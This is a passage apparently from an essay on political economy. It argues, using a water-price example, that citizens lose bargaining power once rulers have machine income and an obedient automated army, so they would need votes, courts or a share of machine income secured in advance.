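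Even a ruler who paid everyone could change his mind, and people would have little protection if he did. In the earlier example, a temporary cut in the water price was worth 19 to a household that could threaten the council one year in ten. If the household will never be able to threaten the council again, the cut is worth only the 10 it saves this year. People who foresaw this would have good reason to demand votes, independent courts or a legal share of the machines' income while rulers still needed them. They would also need some way to defend those rights afterwards, because a ruler with an obedient automated army could ignore a court order as easily as he could stop a payment.
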